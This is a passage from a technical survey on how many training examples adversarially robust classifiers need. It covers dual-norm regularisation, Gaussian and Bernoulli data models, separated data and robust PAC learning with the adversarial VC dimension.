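The factor D = max(1, d^(1 − 1/r − 1/p)) in the attack term for linear classifiers equals 1 exactly when 1/r + 1/p ≥ 1, that is, when p ≤ r*. A learner who knows the attack norm can therefore keep the attack term free of dimension dependence by bounding the p-norm of the weights for some p between 1 and r*. Awasthi and colleagues recommend this choice and add that any other p brings an unavoidable dimension-dependent penalty.

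In practice, learners usually use regularisation, which adds a multiple λ of the weight norm to the training loss, instead of a hard limit W. For a convex loss, the classifier that results from a given λ also minimises the training loss under some limit W, so the advice about p applies to regularisation too.

| Attack norm | D for p = 1 | D for p = 2 | D for p = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 (r* = ∞) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
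| ℓ2 (r* = 2) | 1 | 1 | √d |
| ℓ∞ (r* = 1) | 1 | √d | d |

Suppose that a linear classifier separates the animals in CIFAR-10 from the vehicles, with d = 3,072, m = 50,000 and an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 8/255. The attack term εWD/(2√m) is then about 0.00007W for p = 1, 0.0039W for p = 2 and 0.22W for p = ∞. Going from p = 2 to p = 1 cuts it by a factor of 55. If the attack term were all that mattered, this would reduce the number of examples needed by a factor of 3,072.

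### Dense images already carry the dimension

The ordinary complexity term can also depend on dimension, through the length of the examples. Yin and colleagues note that this term has no explicit dependence on d, and for p = 2 it is at most W/√m times the root-mean-square length of the examples. But an image whose pixels have a root-mean-square value of q has length q√d. With q = 0.5, a CIFAR-10 image has length 27.7 and the ordinary term is about 0.124W. The attack term adds only 3% to this. In general, the ratio of the attack term to the ordinary term is ε/(2q), which does not depend on d. To make up for a 3% increase in complexity, a learner needs about 6% more examples.

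This comparison uses an upper bound on the ordinary term, but for p = 2 the true value is at least 1/√2 of that bound, so the attack term is at most 4.4% of that true value. The attack does not affect the lower bound on the adversarial complexity here either, because the bound's attack term is only 0.0027W and the ordinary complexity is more than thirty times as large. The penalty that Awasthi and colleagues call unavoidable does exist, but it can be negligible for dense images.

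The argument is weaker when pixel values are small compared with the budget. On MNIST, the root-mean-square pixel value is about 0.33 and a common budget is 0.3, so the attack term is about 45% of the ordinary one. Sparse data are an extreme case, because an ℓ∞ adversary can change every coordinate, including those that are zero. If each example has s nonzero entries out of d, all with absolute value 0.5, the ratio of the attack term to the ordinary one is ε√(d/s). With d = 3,072 and ε = 8/255, this ratio reaches 1 at s = 3.

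For p = 1, the ordinary term also shrinks. If every pixel has a root-mean-square value of 0.5 across the sample, Massart's lemma bounds the ordinary term by about 0.0093W. At equal W, switching from p = 2 to p = 1 reduces the total from 0.128W to 0.0094W, but 97% of that reduction comes from the ordinary term, so most of the apparent advantage of ℓ1 would remain without an adversary.

### Sparse and dense targets

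However, comparing the two classes at the same W is unfair, because the same classifier can need a much larger W in the ℓ1 class. A weight vector with 3,072 equal entries and an ℓ2 norm of 1 has an ℓ1 norm of 55.4. If the best classifier looks like this, the ℓ1 class contains it only when W is at least 55.4. The attack term is then 55.4 × 0.00007 = 0.0039, the same as for p = 2, but the ordinary term rises from 0.124 to 0.52. The total is therefore larger than for p = 2, and it still depends on the dimension through W.

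Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024), in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, work this objection out for data that some linear classifier labels robustly. Suppose that a weight vector w° gives every example a worst-case margin of at least 1. A learner who sets W = ‖w°‖ₚ can then bring the adversarial ρ-margin loss on the sample to zero with ρ = 1. For an ℓ∞ attack, the robust margin bound leaves a robust error of at most

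- p = 1: (‖w°‖₁/√m)·(2√(2 log(2d))·max‖xᵢ‖∞ + ε),
- p = 2: (‖w°‖₂/√m)·(2·max‖xᵢ‖₂ + ε√d),

plus the usual confidence term. (The printed proposition has smaller constants and omits the condition that the margin be at least 1. Without some such condition the bound is false, since it would promise a small error even when the margins are tiny.)

Which of the two is smaller depends on how many entries of w° and of the data are nonzero. In the table below, a sparse vector has s nonzero entries, a dense one has d, and all nonzero entries are of order 1. The bounds omit constants and the common factor 1/√m.

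| True weights | Data | Bound for ℓ1 | Bound for ℓ2 | Smaller bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sparse | dense | s√(log d) + εs | √(sd) + ε√(sd) | ℓ1 at every budget, if s is small |
| sparse | sparse | s√(log d) + εs | s + ε√(sd) | similar at ε = 0, ℓ1 as ε grows |
| dense | dense | d√(log d) + εd | d + εd | ℓ2 by a logarithmic factor, similar as ε grows |
| dense | sparse | d√(log d) + εd | √(sd) + εd | ℓ2 |

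Under these bounds, ℓ1 regularisation helps when the label depends on a few coordinates, but not when it depends a little on all of them. In the CIFAR-10 example, if s of the true weights are nonzero and equal in size, the ℓ1 bound on the complexity is smaller than the ℓ2 bound for s up to 184. Without an attack, the limit is 176, so the attack hardly changes the choice of norm.

The choice of norm matters more when the weights and the data are both sparse, because the two norms then give roughly equal bounds without an attack, and only the ℓ2 bound gains a factor of √d under attack. Even then, the ℓ1 bound may be smaller only when the attack budget ε is large. With d = 3,072 and 30 nonzero entries of size 1 in both the weights and the examples, ε must exceed about 0.7, because the factor √(2 log(2d)) in the ℓ1 bound is 4.2 rather than 1. A bound that accounted for how often each coordinate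 is nonzero could lower this threshold.

These comparisons are between upper bounds, and the method with the looser bound may still be better. Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024), in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, avoid this problem by calculating the exact limit of the robust error for Gaussian inputs as m and d grow in a fixed ratio. They split the robust error into the ordinary error and the boundary error, which is the share of points that the classifier gets right until the adversary moves them. The attack budget ε and the attack norm affect the boundary error only through ε‖w‖ᵣ*/‖w‖₂, up to scaling. For an ℓ∞ attack, the ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ ranges from 1, for a single nonzero weight, to √d, for equal weights. Among classifiers at the same angle to the true weights, those with a smaller ratio have a lower robust error, so penalizing the ℓ1 norm can reduce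 the robust error itself as well as the gap.

Vilucchio and colleagues conclude that regularising in the dual norm of the attack can significantly improve both robustness and accuracy, and that the choice of norm matters more as ε grows when data are scarce. The true weights in their model are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, so they are dense in the table's sense, and for dense weights the bounds give ℓ1 a tie at best. Regularising in the dual norm may therefore help for some dense targets too, at least when the attack budget is large and the sample is small.

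### Experiments with an ℓ1 penalty

Yin and colleagues (2019) also trained their ten-class linear classifiers for MNIST with an ℓ1 penalty, adding λ times the ℓ1 norm of the weights to the cross-entropy loss (the multiclass logistic loss). They computed the worst ℓ∞ perturbations exactly. For each combination of ε and λ, they trained ten times, each time on a fresh sample of 1,000 images. The robust generalization gap fell as λ increased.

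They then trained a four-layer ReLU network, with two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones, on the whole MNIST training set. They used PGD both to train the network and to measure its errors. The gap again fell as λ increased.

These results agree with the theory but only weakly support ℓ1 in particular. The experiments varied the strength of the ℓ1 penalty but did not compare it with an ℓ2 penalty, which would also shrink the weights and could narrow the gap. A smaller gap also does not imply a smaller robust error, since a large enough λ closes the gap by setting all the weights of a linear classifier to zero.

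### Adversarial training as a penalty on the dual norm

Adversarial training of a linear model already penalises the norm that the matching rule recommends. The attack takes ε‖w‖ᵣ* off every margin, so a larger dual norm costs the learner something at every example. The effect is easiest to study in linear regression with the squared error, where the attack adds ε‖w‖ᵣ* to every absolute error. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, start from the resulting formula for the average adversarial loss:

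(1/m) Σᵢ (|yᵢ − w·xᵢ| + ε‖w‖ᵣ*)².

Expanding the square gives the ordinary average squared error, plus 2ε‖w‖ᵣ* times the average absolute error, plus ε²‖w‖ᵣ*². For an ℓ∞ attack, the penalty is on the ℓ1 norm, as in the Lasso, which minimises the squared error plus λ‖w‖₁ and tends to set many weights to zero. For an ℓ2 attack, the penalty resembles that of ridge regression, which adds λ‖w‖₂² to the squared error. On a dataset of 442 diabetes patients with ten variables each, Ribeiro and colleagues found that ℓ∞ adversarial training and the Lasso gave almost indistinguishable weights as ε and λ varied.

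When d exceeds m, many weight vectors usually fit the training data perfectly. Ridge regression approaches the one with the smallest ℓ2 norm only as λ goes to zero, whereas adversarial training against an ℓ2 attack reaches it at a positive budget ε. For a single training example with y = 1 and ‖x‖₂ = 1, the best weights have the form w = t·x. Ridge regression minimises (1 − t)² + λt², so t = 1/(1 + λ), which shrinks gradually as λ grows. Adversarial training minimises (|1 − t| + ε|t|)², so t = 1 for every ε below 1 and t = 0 for every ε above 1.

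Of the weight vectors that fit all m examples perfectly, the one with the smallest dual norm is optimal for budgets ε up to 1/(m·max|αᵢ|), where the αᵢ maximise Σ αᵢyᵢ subject to ‖Σ αᵢxᵢ‖ᵣ ≤ 1. In simulations with 60 examples and 200 features, the training error jumped at this predicted budget. The zero vector is optimal once ε exceeds ‖Σ yᵢxᵢ‖ᵣ / Σ|yᵢ|.

Ribeiro and colleagues also studied mismatched norms. For the perfect fit with the smallest ℓ2 norm under an ℓ∞ attack, their bound on the extra error grows with √d, the same factor that appears in the linear classification theorem for p = 2 and r = ∞.

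In classification, the built-in penalty is less reliable. If some classifier has a positive worst-case margin on every training example, multiplying its weights by a large number drives the logistic or exponential loss toward zero, and the term ε‖w‖ᵣ* does nothing to stop this. The training algorithm then determines which classifier the learner gets. Tsilivis and colleagues prove that for the exponential loss and very small steps, gradient descent approaches the direction of the solution to

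minimise ‖w‖₂ subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ) − ε‖w‖ᵣ* ≥ 1 for every i.

Coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, minimises ‖w‖₁ under the same constraints. A learner who uses gradient descent to train against an ℓ∞ attack therefore still regularises the ℓ2 norm of the weights.

In their simulations with Gaussian data, the two algorithms had similar generalization gaps without an attack, but gradient descent had a larger robust gap than coordinate descent under an ℓ∞ attack. Writing each weight as wⱼ = aⱼ² − bⱼ² and running gradient descent on a and b also reduced the robust gap, although this does not change the set of linear classifiers. This is a more direct comparison of norms than the MNIST experiments, since both algorithms trained on the same problem. For neural networks on image data, Tsilivis and colleagues found evidence that the choice of algorithm affects robustness more as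 the perturbation budget grows.

### A budget that does not depend on the noise

Learners also use adversarial training to improve accuracy on unaltered data, in which case ε is a setting to tune and not a description of an attacker. Suppose that yᵢ = w°·xᵢ + nᵢ, where nᵢ is random noise with standard deviation σ. The standard guarantee for the Lasso requires λ > 3‖Σ nᵢxᵢ‖∞/m, which grows in proportion to σ, so the learner has to know or estimate the noise level. For ℓ∞ adversarial training, Ribeiro and colleagues need only

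ε > 3‖Σ nᵢxᵢ‖∞ / Σ|nᵢ|.

Doubling the noise doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so σ cancels. This works because the weight on ‖w‖₁ in the expanded square contains the average absolute error, which rises with the noise, so the penalty adjusts automatically.

Under this condition, the average squared difference between the predictions and the noise-free values at the training inputs is at most 8ε‖w°‖₁·(average |nᵢ| + 10ε‖w°‖₁). For bounded inputs and Gaussian noise, a budget ε of order √(log d/m) satisfies the condition with high probability. The first term of the bound is then of order σ‖w°‖₁√(log d/m), which matches the Lasso with a well-chosen λ. The second term, 80ε²‖w°‖₁², does not shrink with the noise, so the bound no longer matches the Lasso when the data are nearly noiseless.

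In an experiment on wheat genetics, Ribeiro and colleagues replaced the unknown noise in the formula with random normal numbers. The resulting budget gave errors comparable to those of the Lasso with λ chosen by five-fold cross-validation, which tries many values on held-out data.

However, the guarantee concerns ordinary error and gives a defender no reason to choose a particular budget. With d = 3,072, m = 50,000 and a root-mean-square value of 0.5 in each coordinate, the condition requires ε to be about 0.035 for Gaussian noise of any size, which is coincidentally close to 8/255, or 0.031. Using four times as many examples halves the required ε, but an attacker's budget does not depend on how much data the defender has collected.

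*Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to kernel regression, which fits a linear function f to a transformed input φ(x) that may have infinitely many coordinates. The adversary perturbs φ(x) instead of x, and its budget is measured in the feature space's norm. The adversarial loss then has the same form as before, (|y − f(x)| + ε‖f‖)². Because this norm is its own dual, the attack norm and the weight norm match, and even infinitely many features add no dimension factor.

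A large enough feature budget also covers attacks on the input. For the Gaussian kernel exp(−γ‖x − x′‖₂²), an input change of length t moves the features by √(2 − 2exp(−γt²)), so any feature budget of at least that size gives an upper bound on the loss under the input attack. (The paper's table of equivalent budgets omits a square in this formula and so overstates the input changes covered.)

If f° is the true function, adversarial training with a feature budget proportional to 1/√m gives an average squared error of order σ‖f°‖/√m on the training inputs, and setting this budget doesn't require knowing σ. Kernel ridge regression has a bound of the same order only if λ is proportional to σ/‖f°‖. If λ is proportional to 1/√m, its bound is of order (σ² + ‖f°‖²)/√m. The constants in the bounds reduce the advantage of adversarial training. When the budget and λ both equal 1/√m, the leading term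 is 32σ‖f°‖/√m for adversarial training and 2(σ + ‖f°‖)²/√m for kernel ridge regression, so the adversarial bound is lower only if σ and ‖f°‖ differ by a factor of about 14 or more.

On Abalone, a regression dataset of shellfish measurements, the adversarial method with its default feature budget and cross-validated kernel ridge regression both explained 57% of the variance in clean test data. Under an ℓ∞ input attack with a budget of 0.1, the adversarial method explained 13%, while ridge regression did worse than predicting the mean. Fixing the feature budget at 0.1 raised the adversarial method's explained variance to 30% under attack but lowered it to 38% on clean data. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore suggest a feature budget that shrinks as the sample grows for clean data, and a fixed budget proportional to the size of the expected attack for robustness.

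## Data distributions on which robustness needs more examples

The lower bounds on AdvRad for linear classifiers limit only what can be proved with the robust margin bound, and a particular learner might do well with far fewer examples. To prove that robustness itself requires more data, a theorem must describe a family of distributions and show that every learner fails on at least one of them when the sample is too small. One fixed distribution is not enough, because a learner could return the best classifier for it without looking at any data.

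Schmidt and colleagues proved bounds of this kind for two simple models of data. In both, a learner can reach low ordinary error from a single example, so any extra examples are needed only for robustness.

### The Gaussian model

In the first model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and the input x is yθ plus independent normal noise of standard deviation σ in each coordinate. The learner does not know the vector θ, which has length √d, so its coordinates are typically around 1 in size.

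For ordinary accuracy, the learner can take one example (x, y) and use the weights w = yx. The resulting linear classifier has an error of at most β, with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−d/(8(σ² + 1))), provided that

σ ≤ d^(1/4) / (5√(log(1/β))).

For an error of 1%, this means σ ≤ d^(1/4)/10.7.

For robust accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack, the learner averages over the sample and uses w = (1/m) Σ yᵢxᵢ. If σ ≤ d^(1/4)/32, the robust error is at most 1%, with the same probability as before, when

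- m ≥ 1, for ε ≤ d^(−1/4)/4,
- m ≥ 64ε²√d, for ε between d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4.

The lower bound draws the coordinates of θ at random from a standard normal distribution. Any learner, linear or not, then has an expected robust error of at least ½(1 − 1/d) if

m ≤ ε²σ²/(8 log d).

A classifier that always predicts +1 has a robust error of exactly ½, so learning from a sample of this size is little better than ignoring the data. When σ is proportional to d^(1/4), the bound is of order ε²√d/log d, which matches the sufficient number of examples up to the logarithm and constants. The factor √d comes entirely from σ², so this lower bound would shrink if the noise stayed fixed while the dimension grew.

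### An attack that works on every learner

The proof constructs one perturbation for each class from the training data alone. Let z̄ = (1/m) Σ yᵢxᵢ. Given the sample, the unknown θ is normally distributed around

θ̂ = m·z̄/(σ² + m),

so a new positive example is normally distributed around θ̂, and a new negative one around −θ̂ with the same spread. If no coordinate of θ̂ exceeds ε in absolute value, the adversary can subtract θ̂ from every positive example and add it to every negative one. Both classes then have the same distribution, centred at zero, and no classifier can tell them apart.

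Before the learner sees the sample, each coordinate of θ̂ is √(m/(σ² + m)) times a standard normal variable. The largest of d standard normal variables is about √(2 log d) in absolute value, so the attack works as long as m is at most of order ε²σ²/log d.

The adversary does not need to know which classifier the learner chose. Schmidt and colleagues connect this to the finding that adversarial examples made for one neural network often fool another.

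### The arithmetic in 100 million dimensions

The averaging classifier is simple enough to calculate its error directly. Suppose that θ has standard normal coordinates, and let u = √(1 + σ²/m). Every coordinate of w is then normal with standard deviation u, so for large d

w·θ ≈ d, ‖w‖₂ ≈ u√d, ‖w‖₁ ≈ √(2/π)·u·d.

On a new example, the margin has mean w·θ and standard deviation σ‖w‖₂, and the attack takes off ε‖w‖₁. Measured in standard deviations, the average worst-case margin is

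√d/(σu) − ε·√(2/π)·√d/σ.

The first term grows with the sample size m because u falls towards 1, while the second term does not depend on m. The table uses σ = d^(1/4)/2 and ε = 1/4.

| d | Ordinary error, one example | Robust error, one example | Examples for 1% robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.004% | about 53% | 3 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.003% | about 100% | 15 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.003% | about 100% | 117 |

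In the last row, σ = 50. After one example the average margin is 4 standard deviations, which is more than enough for ordinary accuracy, but the attack subtracts 40. The learner needs 117 examples to bring the first term to 42.

Other learners may do better than averaging, but with four examples every learner has an expected robust error of at least 48%, because the largest of the 100 million coordinates of θ̂ is below ¼ with a probability of about 96%. The minimum number of examples needed in this case is between 5 and 117.

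These numbers use more noise than the theorem for the averaging classifier allows. With σ = d^(1/4)/32 and the same d and ε, its guarantee requires 40,000 examples, while the general lower bound is 0.004, too small to exclude any sample size. The requirement grows with d at the same rate in both results, but their constants differ greatly. For the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, the lower bound is below one example even with the larger noise. The model may therefore explain the gap on real images, but it gives no estimate of how many images would close it.

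### Paying with unlabelled data

The extra examples need not have labels. Carmon and colleagues (2019) and two other groups showed that a learner given unlabelled data can reach high robust accuracy with only as many labels as ordinary learning requires, according to *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (Dan, Wei and Ravikumar, 2020).

The last row of the table suggests how this can work. One labelled example gives a classifier with an ordinary error of 0.003%. The learner can use this classifier to label 117 fresh inputs, almost certainly without a mistake, and then average the newly labelled inputs. This reduces the number of labels needed but not the total number of examples. The lower bound still applies to that total, because a learner given every label could ignore the extra ones.

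### The Bernoulli model

In the second model, every coordinate of θ and x is +1 or −1. Each coordinate of x equals the corresponding coordinate of yθ with probability ½ + b, so b measures how much a single coordinate reveals about the label. Schmidt and colleagues designed the model to resemble MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or white.

One example is again enough for an ordinary error of β if b ≥ (log(1/β)/(2d))^(1/4). With d = 10,000 and β = 1%, this gives b = 0.123, so each coordinate is right about 62% of the time.

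Linear classifiers need many more examples to be robust on this distribution. A weight vector w has an average margin of 2b(w·θ), which an ℓ∞ attack of size ε can reduce by ε‖w‖₁. Even the ideal weights w = θ have an average margin of 2bd, which an attack with ε = 2b = 0.25 cancels. Weights copied from one example have many wrong signs and an average margin of about 4b²d, which an attack with ε of about 0.06 cancels.

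More examples correct more of the signs. The excess of right signs over wrong ones grows roughly like b√m, so the learner needs m of order ε²/b⁴. With b proportional to d^(−1/4), this is of order ε²d. The theorem confirms this rate up to a logarithm: for ε < 3b and any γ between 0 and ½, every learner that returns a linear classifier has an expected robust error of at least ½ − γ if

m ≤ c·ε²γ²d/log(d/γ).

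A linear classifier can tolerate perturbations of order d^(−1/4), and at that size robust learning again needs about √d examples. For ε above 3b, no linear classifier has a small robust error, however large the sample.

A non-linear step removes the need for extra examples. Before applying the weights, the classifier replaces each coordinate of the input with its sign. An adversary with ε < 1 cannot change the sign of a coordinate that is +1 or −1, so this step removes the perturbation, and one example suffices for a robust error of 1%. With d = 10,000 and ε = 0.5, this classifier still needs only one example, while linear classifiers fail at any sample size.

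Schmidt and colleagues tested the idea by replacing the first layer of an MNIST network with a fixed thresholding layer. The network then needed significantly fewer examples to become robust. The same change made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose colour values are not close to binary.

They also trained networks on subsets of different sizes from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 images of house numbers. On all three, reaching a given level of robust accuracy took many more images than reaching the same level of ordinary accuracy. On SVHN, the only one large enough to show a plateau, ordinary accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did. These experiments compare trained networks, so they cannot show how much of the gap is due to the data and how much is due to adversarial training failing to make full use of the images.

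### Classes that do not overlap

Normal distributions have unbounded tails, so the two classes in the Gaussian model always overlap and no classifier is perfect. In many practical problems the classes seem to be well separated, and robustness might need no extra examples there. This possibility hardly affects the numbers in the table, where the overlap is negligible, but it does matter for lower bounds that depend on the best robust error being higher than the best ordinary error.

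In *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2020) assume that some linear classifier has zero robust error. They describe the data by its aspect ratio A, the largest ℓ2 distance between two points divided by the ℓ2 margin. The margin is the distance from the best separating hyperplane to the nearest point. The support vector machine, which chooses the hyperplane with the largest margin on m training examples, has an expected ordinary error of order A²/m in any dimension.

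If A > 20 and the attack norm is any ℓr with r > 1, then for every learner and every sample size m, there is a separable distribution with aspect ratio at most A on which the expected robust error is at least c·d/m. Reaching robust error τ can therefore take on the order of d/τ examples, compared with A²/τ for ordinary error.

On the hard distributions, exactly one linear classifier is robust at budget ε, and none is robust at a larger budget. To find that classifier, the learner needs examples very close to the edges of both classes, and the number of such examples it needs grows with d. For ordinary accuracy, any hyperplane that separates the classes is enough.

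The hard distribution in the theorem may depend on the learner and on m, so the theorem does not describe how the error falls on one fixed distribution as data accumulate. Since A² is always above 400, the two rates show a gap only when the dimension is well above 400, and the factor by which it must exceed 400 depends on unspecified constants.

An older argument from the VC dimension of linear classifiers also gives a robust error of order d/m. But the distributions it uses may have tiny margins, in which case ordinary learning could be just as slow. This is also why the lower bounds here are compatible with *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) and *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026), which find that robustness requires no extra examples when the comparison is with ordinary learning on its own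 worst distribution.

When the classes are further apart than the attack requires, the number of examples needed for robust learning can be independent of the dimension. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove this with an adversarial version of the perceptron, an algorithm that goes through the examples one at a time. For each example, the adversarial version finds the worst allowed perturbation x′ under the current weights. If the classifier gets x′ wrong, the algorithm adds y·x′ to the weights, where y is the example's label.

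Let Aε be the aspect ratio after every point is replaced by the set of its allowed perturbations. The standard perceptron argument limits the number of updates to order Aε², and the expected robust error is of order Aε²/m. As ε approaches the largest budget that any linear classifier can withstand, the margin between the enlarged classes goes to zero and Aε goes to infinity, so the guarantee becomes vacuous where the lower bound applies.

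For a fixed Aε, this rate is independent of dimension, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe it, but Aε can itself depend on dimension. An ℓ∞ ball of radius ε has an ℓ2 diameter of 2ε√d, so under an ℓ∞ attack Aε stays bounded only if the remaining margin also grows in proportion to ε√d. The same mismatch between an ℓ∞ attack and ℓ2 geometry puts √d into the attack term for p = 2. For CIFAR-10 and ε = 8/255, the diameter is about 3.5, which is small compared with a typical image's ℓ2 norm of 28 but may not be small compared with the margin.

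### Sharp rates for Gaussian data

Schmidt and colleagues ask how many examples are needed to bring the robust error down to 1%, while Dan and colleagues ask how fast it approaches the best possible value as the number of examples grows. Dan and colleagues' model allows any covariance between the coordinates and an attack in any norm, and it does not require the classes to be far apart.

For independent noise with σ = 1 and class means θ and −θ, the best ordinary classifier's error is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds ‖θ‖₂. An adversary can shift each class mean towards the other by any vector z with ‖z‖ᵣ ≤ ε. The best robust error is the same probability with ‖θ‖₂ replaced by the minimum of ‖θ − z‖₂ over all such z. Twice this minimum is the adversarial signal-to-noise ratio a, which equals a₀ = 2‖θ‖₂ when there is no attack.

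Two problems that are equally easy without an adversary can differ greatly in difficulty with one. For example, when d = 100 and an ℓ∞ attack has ε = 0.6, a mean with all coordinates equal to 0.6 and a mean of (6, 0, …, 0) both have length 6 and give a best ordinary error of about one in a billion. The attack cancels the first mean, so the best robust error is ½. It shortens the second only to 5.4, so the best robust error is about 3 in 100 million.

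The best robust classifier uses the weights θ − z for the optimal z. Under an ℓ∞ attack, this means moving every coordinate of θ towards zero by ε and dropping those smaller than ε. Dan and colleagues estimate θ and the covariance from the sample and solve the same minimisation with the estimates. The robust error of the resulting classifier exceeds the best possible one by at most order

a·e^(−a²/8)·d/m.

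They also prove that no learner can improve on e^(−a²/8)·d/m except for lower-order changes in the exponent. In contrast, the averaging classifier of Schmidt and colleagues does not always approach the best robust error, even with unlimited data, because it keeps the coordinates that an ℓ∞ adversary can cancel.

Ordinary learning has the same rate with a₀ in place of a. If the attack reduces the ratio from 6 to 4, the best achievable error rises from 0.13% to 2.3%, and getting within a fixed absolute distance of it takes about e^2.5, or 12, times as many examples, ignoring the factor a. In each setting, the excess error is roughly d/m times the best achievable error for that setting, so coming within, say, 10% of the best error in relative terms takes a similar number of examples with or without the adversary.

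The excess falls as 1/m, so halving it takes twice as many examples, whereas the robust margin bound would require four times as many. But these rates apply to large samples. The method inverts an estimated covariance matrix, which requires more than d examples, and the case of 117 examples in 100 million dimensions has far fewer.

### When more data makes ordinary performance worse

Adversarially trained classifiers often do worse on unaltered inputs than ordinary ones. In *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) prove that more training data can widen this gap rather than close it. They measure the gap as the difference in loss on unaltered test data between a robustly trained model and an ordinary one, which is separate from the robust generalization gap.

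The analysis uses Gaussian data, an ℓ∞ attack of size ε, weights between −1 and 1, and the loss −y(w·x), which rewards large margins. With this loss, each weight can be optimised separately. Let zⱼ be the sample average of yxⱼ. Ordinary training sets wⱼ to the sign of zⱼ. Robust training maximises wⱼzⱼ − ε|wⱼ|, so it sets wⱼ to the sign of zⱼ if |zⱼ| > ε and to 0 otherwise. Suppose yxⱼ has the same true mean θ₀ > 0 and standard deviation σ for every coordinate j.

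If ε < θ₀, both models end up with the right weights, but the robust one gets there later. The gap therefore grows at first, at least while

m < max(3/2, 2 log(1/(1 − ε/θ₀)))·(σ/θ₀)²,

and eventually shrinks to zero. With θ₀ = 1 and σ = 2, it grows up to at least 18 examples for ε = 0.9 and 36 for ε = 0.99. If ε > θ₀, the gap grows with every additional example and approaches θ₀ per coordinate.

*The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (Min, Chen and Karbasi, 2020) examines the robust model's ordinary loss on its own. When ε > θ₀, this loss eventually rises as training data is added. For θ₀ = 1, σ = 2 and ε = 1.2, the expected robust weight is 0.41 with 4 examples, 0.16 with 100 and 0.02 with 400. With few examples, noise sometimes raises a coordinate's average above ε, and the model then uses that coordinate, which helps on unaltered data. With many examples, the averages rarely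 exceed ε, so the model gives almost no weight to any coordinate, since the adversary can overpower them all.

Min and colleagues also report an intermediate regime, with ε slightly below θ₀, in which the ordinary loss falls, rises and falls again. This does not follow from the loss they define. The expected robust weight is

Φ((θ₀ − ε)√m/σ) + Φ((θ₀ + ε)√m/σ) − 1,

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, and for every ε below θ₀ this increases with m. The rise in the loss does appear if the weight takes the wrong sign, instead of 0, whenever |zⱼ| < ε. The same slip would explain why the limit that Chen and colleagues print for the gap is exactly twice the correct value. Their results on when the gap grows and shrinks hold either way.

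Extra data can also hurt under other losses. Min and colleagues prove this for the zero-one loss in a small two-dimensional problem with large perturbations, and observe it in simulations with support vector machines and linear regression. In all of these cases, the extra data hurts performance on unaltered inputs. In the Gaussian model with ε > θ₀, the robust learner's behavior is still consistent with its training objective, because every non-zero weight has a negative expected margin under attack.

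## Sample complexity when nothing is assumed about the data

The Gaussian and Bernoulli models assume a particular form for the data distribution. Without such an assumption, a guarantee must cover every distribution. For ordinary classification, Leslie Valiant's 1984 framework of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning sets this standard: a sample size m is sufficient only if the learner reaches error τ with probability at least 1 − δ whatever the distribution. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) notes that the upper and lower bounds on the number of examples needed are both linear in the VC dimension v.

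Robust PAC learning keeps this definition but replaces the error with the robust error. A perturbation map U assigns each input x a non-empty set U(x) of inputs that the adversary may substitute for x. This set can be the ℓr ball of radius ε around x or any other non-empty set. The learner knows U and trains on unaltered examples. In the realizable case, some classifier in the class has zero robust error, and the learner must reach a robust error of at most τ. In the agnostic case, such a classifier may not exist, and the learner must come within τ of the smallest robust error in the class.

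If U(x) contains only x, both cases reduce to ordinary PAC learning. A guarantee that covers all perturbation maps therefore cannot improve on the ordinary rates, although learning under a particular map can be much easier. For example, suppose the adversary may replace any input with any other, and the class contains every classifier. The class has infinite VC dimension, but only a constant classifier can be robust, so in the realizable case one example is enough for the learner to choose the right constant.

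### Halfspaces under attack

Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018), in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, folded the adversary into the class. They replace each classifier by a corrupted version with three possible outputs: +1 if the classifier answers +1 on all of U(x), −1 if it answers −1 on all of U(x), and "always wrong" if it gives both answers. The ordinary error of the corrupted classifier equals the robust error of the original. The adversarial VC dimension vₐ is the largest number of labelled examples on which the corrupted classifiers produce every possible pattern of right and wrong answers. Robust empirical risk minimisation then succeeds in the agnostic case with

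m of order (vₐ·log(vₐ/τ) + log(1/δ))/τ².

A halfspace classifier is a linear classifier with an intercept, sign(w·x + b), and the class of all halfspaces has v = d + 1. Cullina and colleagues proved that vₐ is also d + 1 for every norm-ball attack and every budget, answering a question from Schmidt and colleagues.

The proof starts by scaling w and b so that ‖w‖ᵣ* = 1, which changes no predictions. By the formula for the worst-case margin, the classifier withstands the attack on example i exactly when gᵢ > ε, where gᵢ = yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b). For n fixed examples, the list (g₁, …, gₙ) is a linear function of the d + 1 numbers in w and b, so all possible lists lie in a subspace of dimension at most d + 1. If n > d + 1, some non-zero vector u is perpendicular to this subspace, and we can choose its sign so that its entries sum to at least zero.

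If some classifier withstood the attack on exactly the examples with uᵢ > 0, each product uᵢ(gᵢ − ε) would be at least zero and at least one would be positive, so their sum would be positive. But Σ uᵢgᵢ = 0, so the sum equals −ε·Σ uᵢ, which is at most zero. Therefore, no halfspace can produce this pattern, and vₐ is at most d + 1. The lower bound uses d + 1 points that do not lie on a common hyperplane. Halfspaces can label these points in every way, and moving them far enough apart makes the budget negligible.

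The argument works for any attack set that is closed, convex and symmetric around x. If the adversary can also change j fixed coordinates without limit, vₐ falls to d + 1 − j, because a halfspace that gives any weight to those coordinates is always wrong under attack. On CIFAR-10, if the adversary can overwrite 100 fixed colour values, vₐ is 2,973 instead of 3,073.

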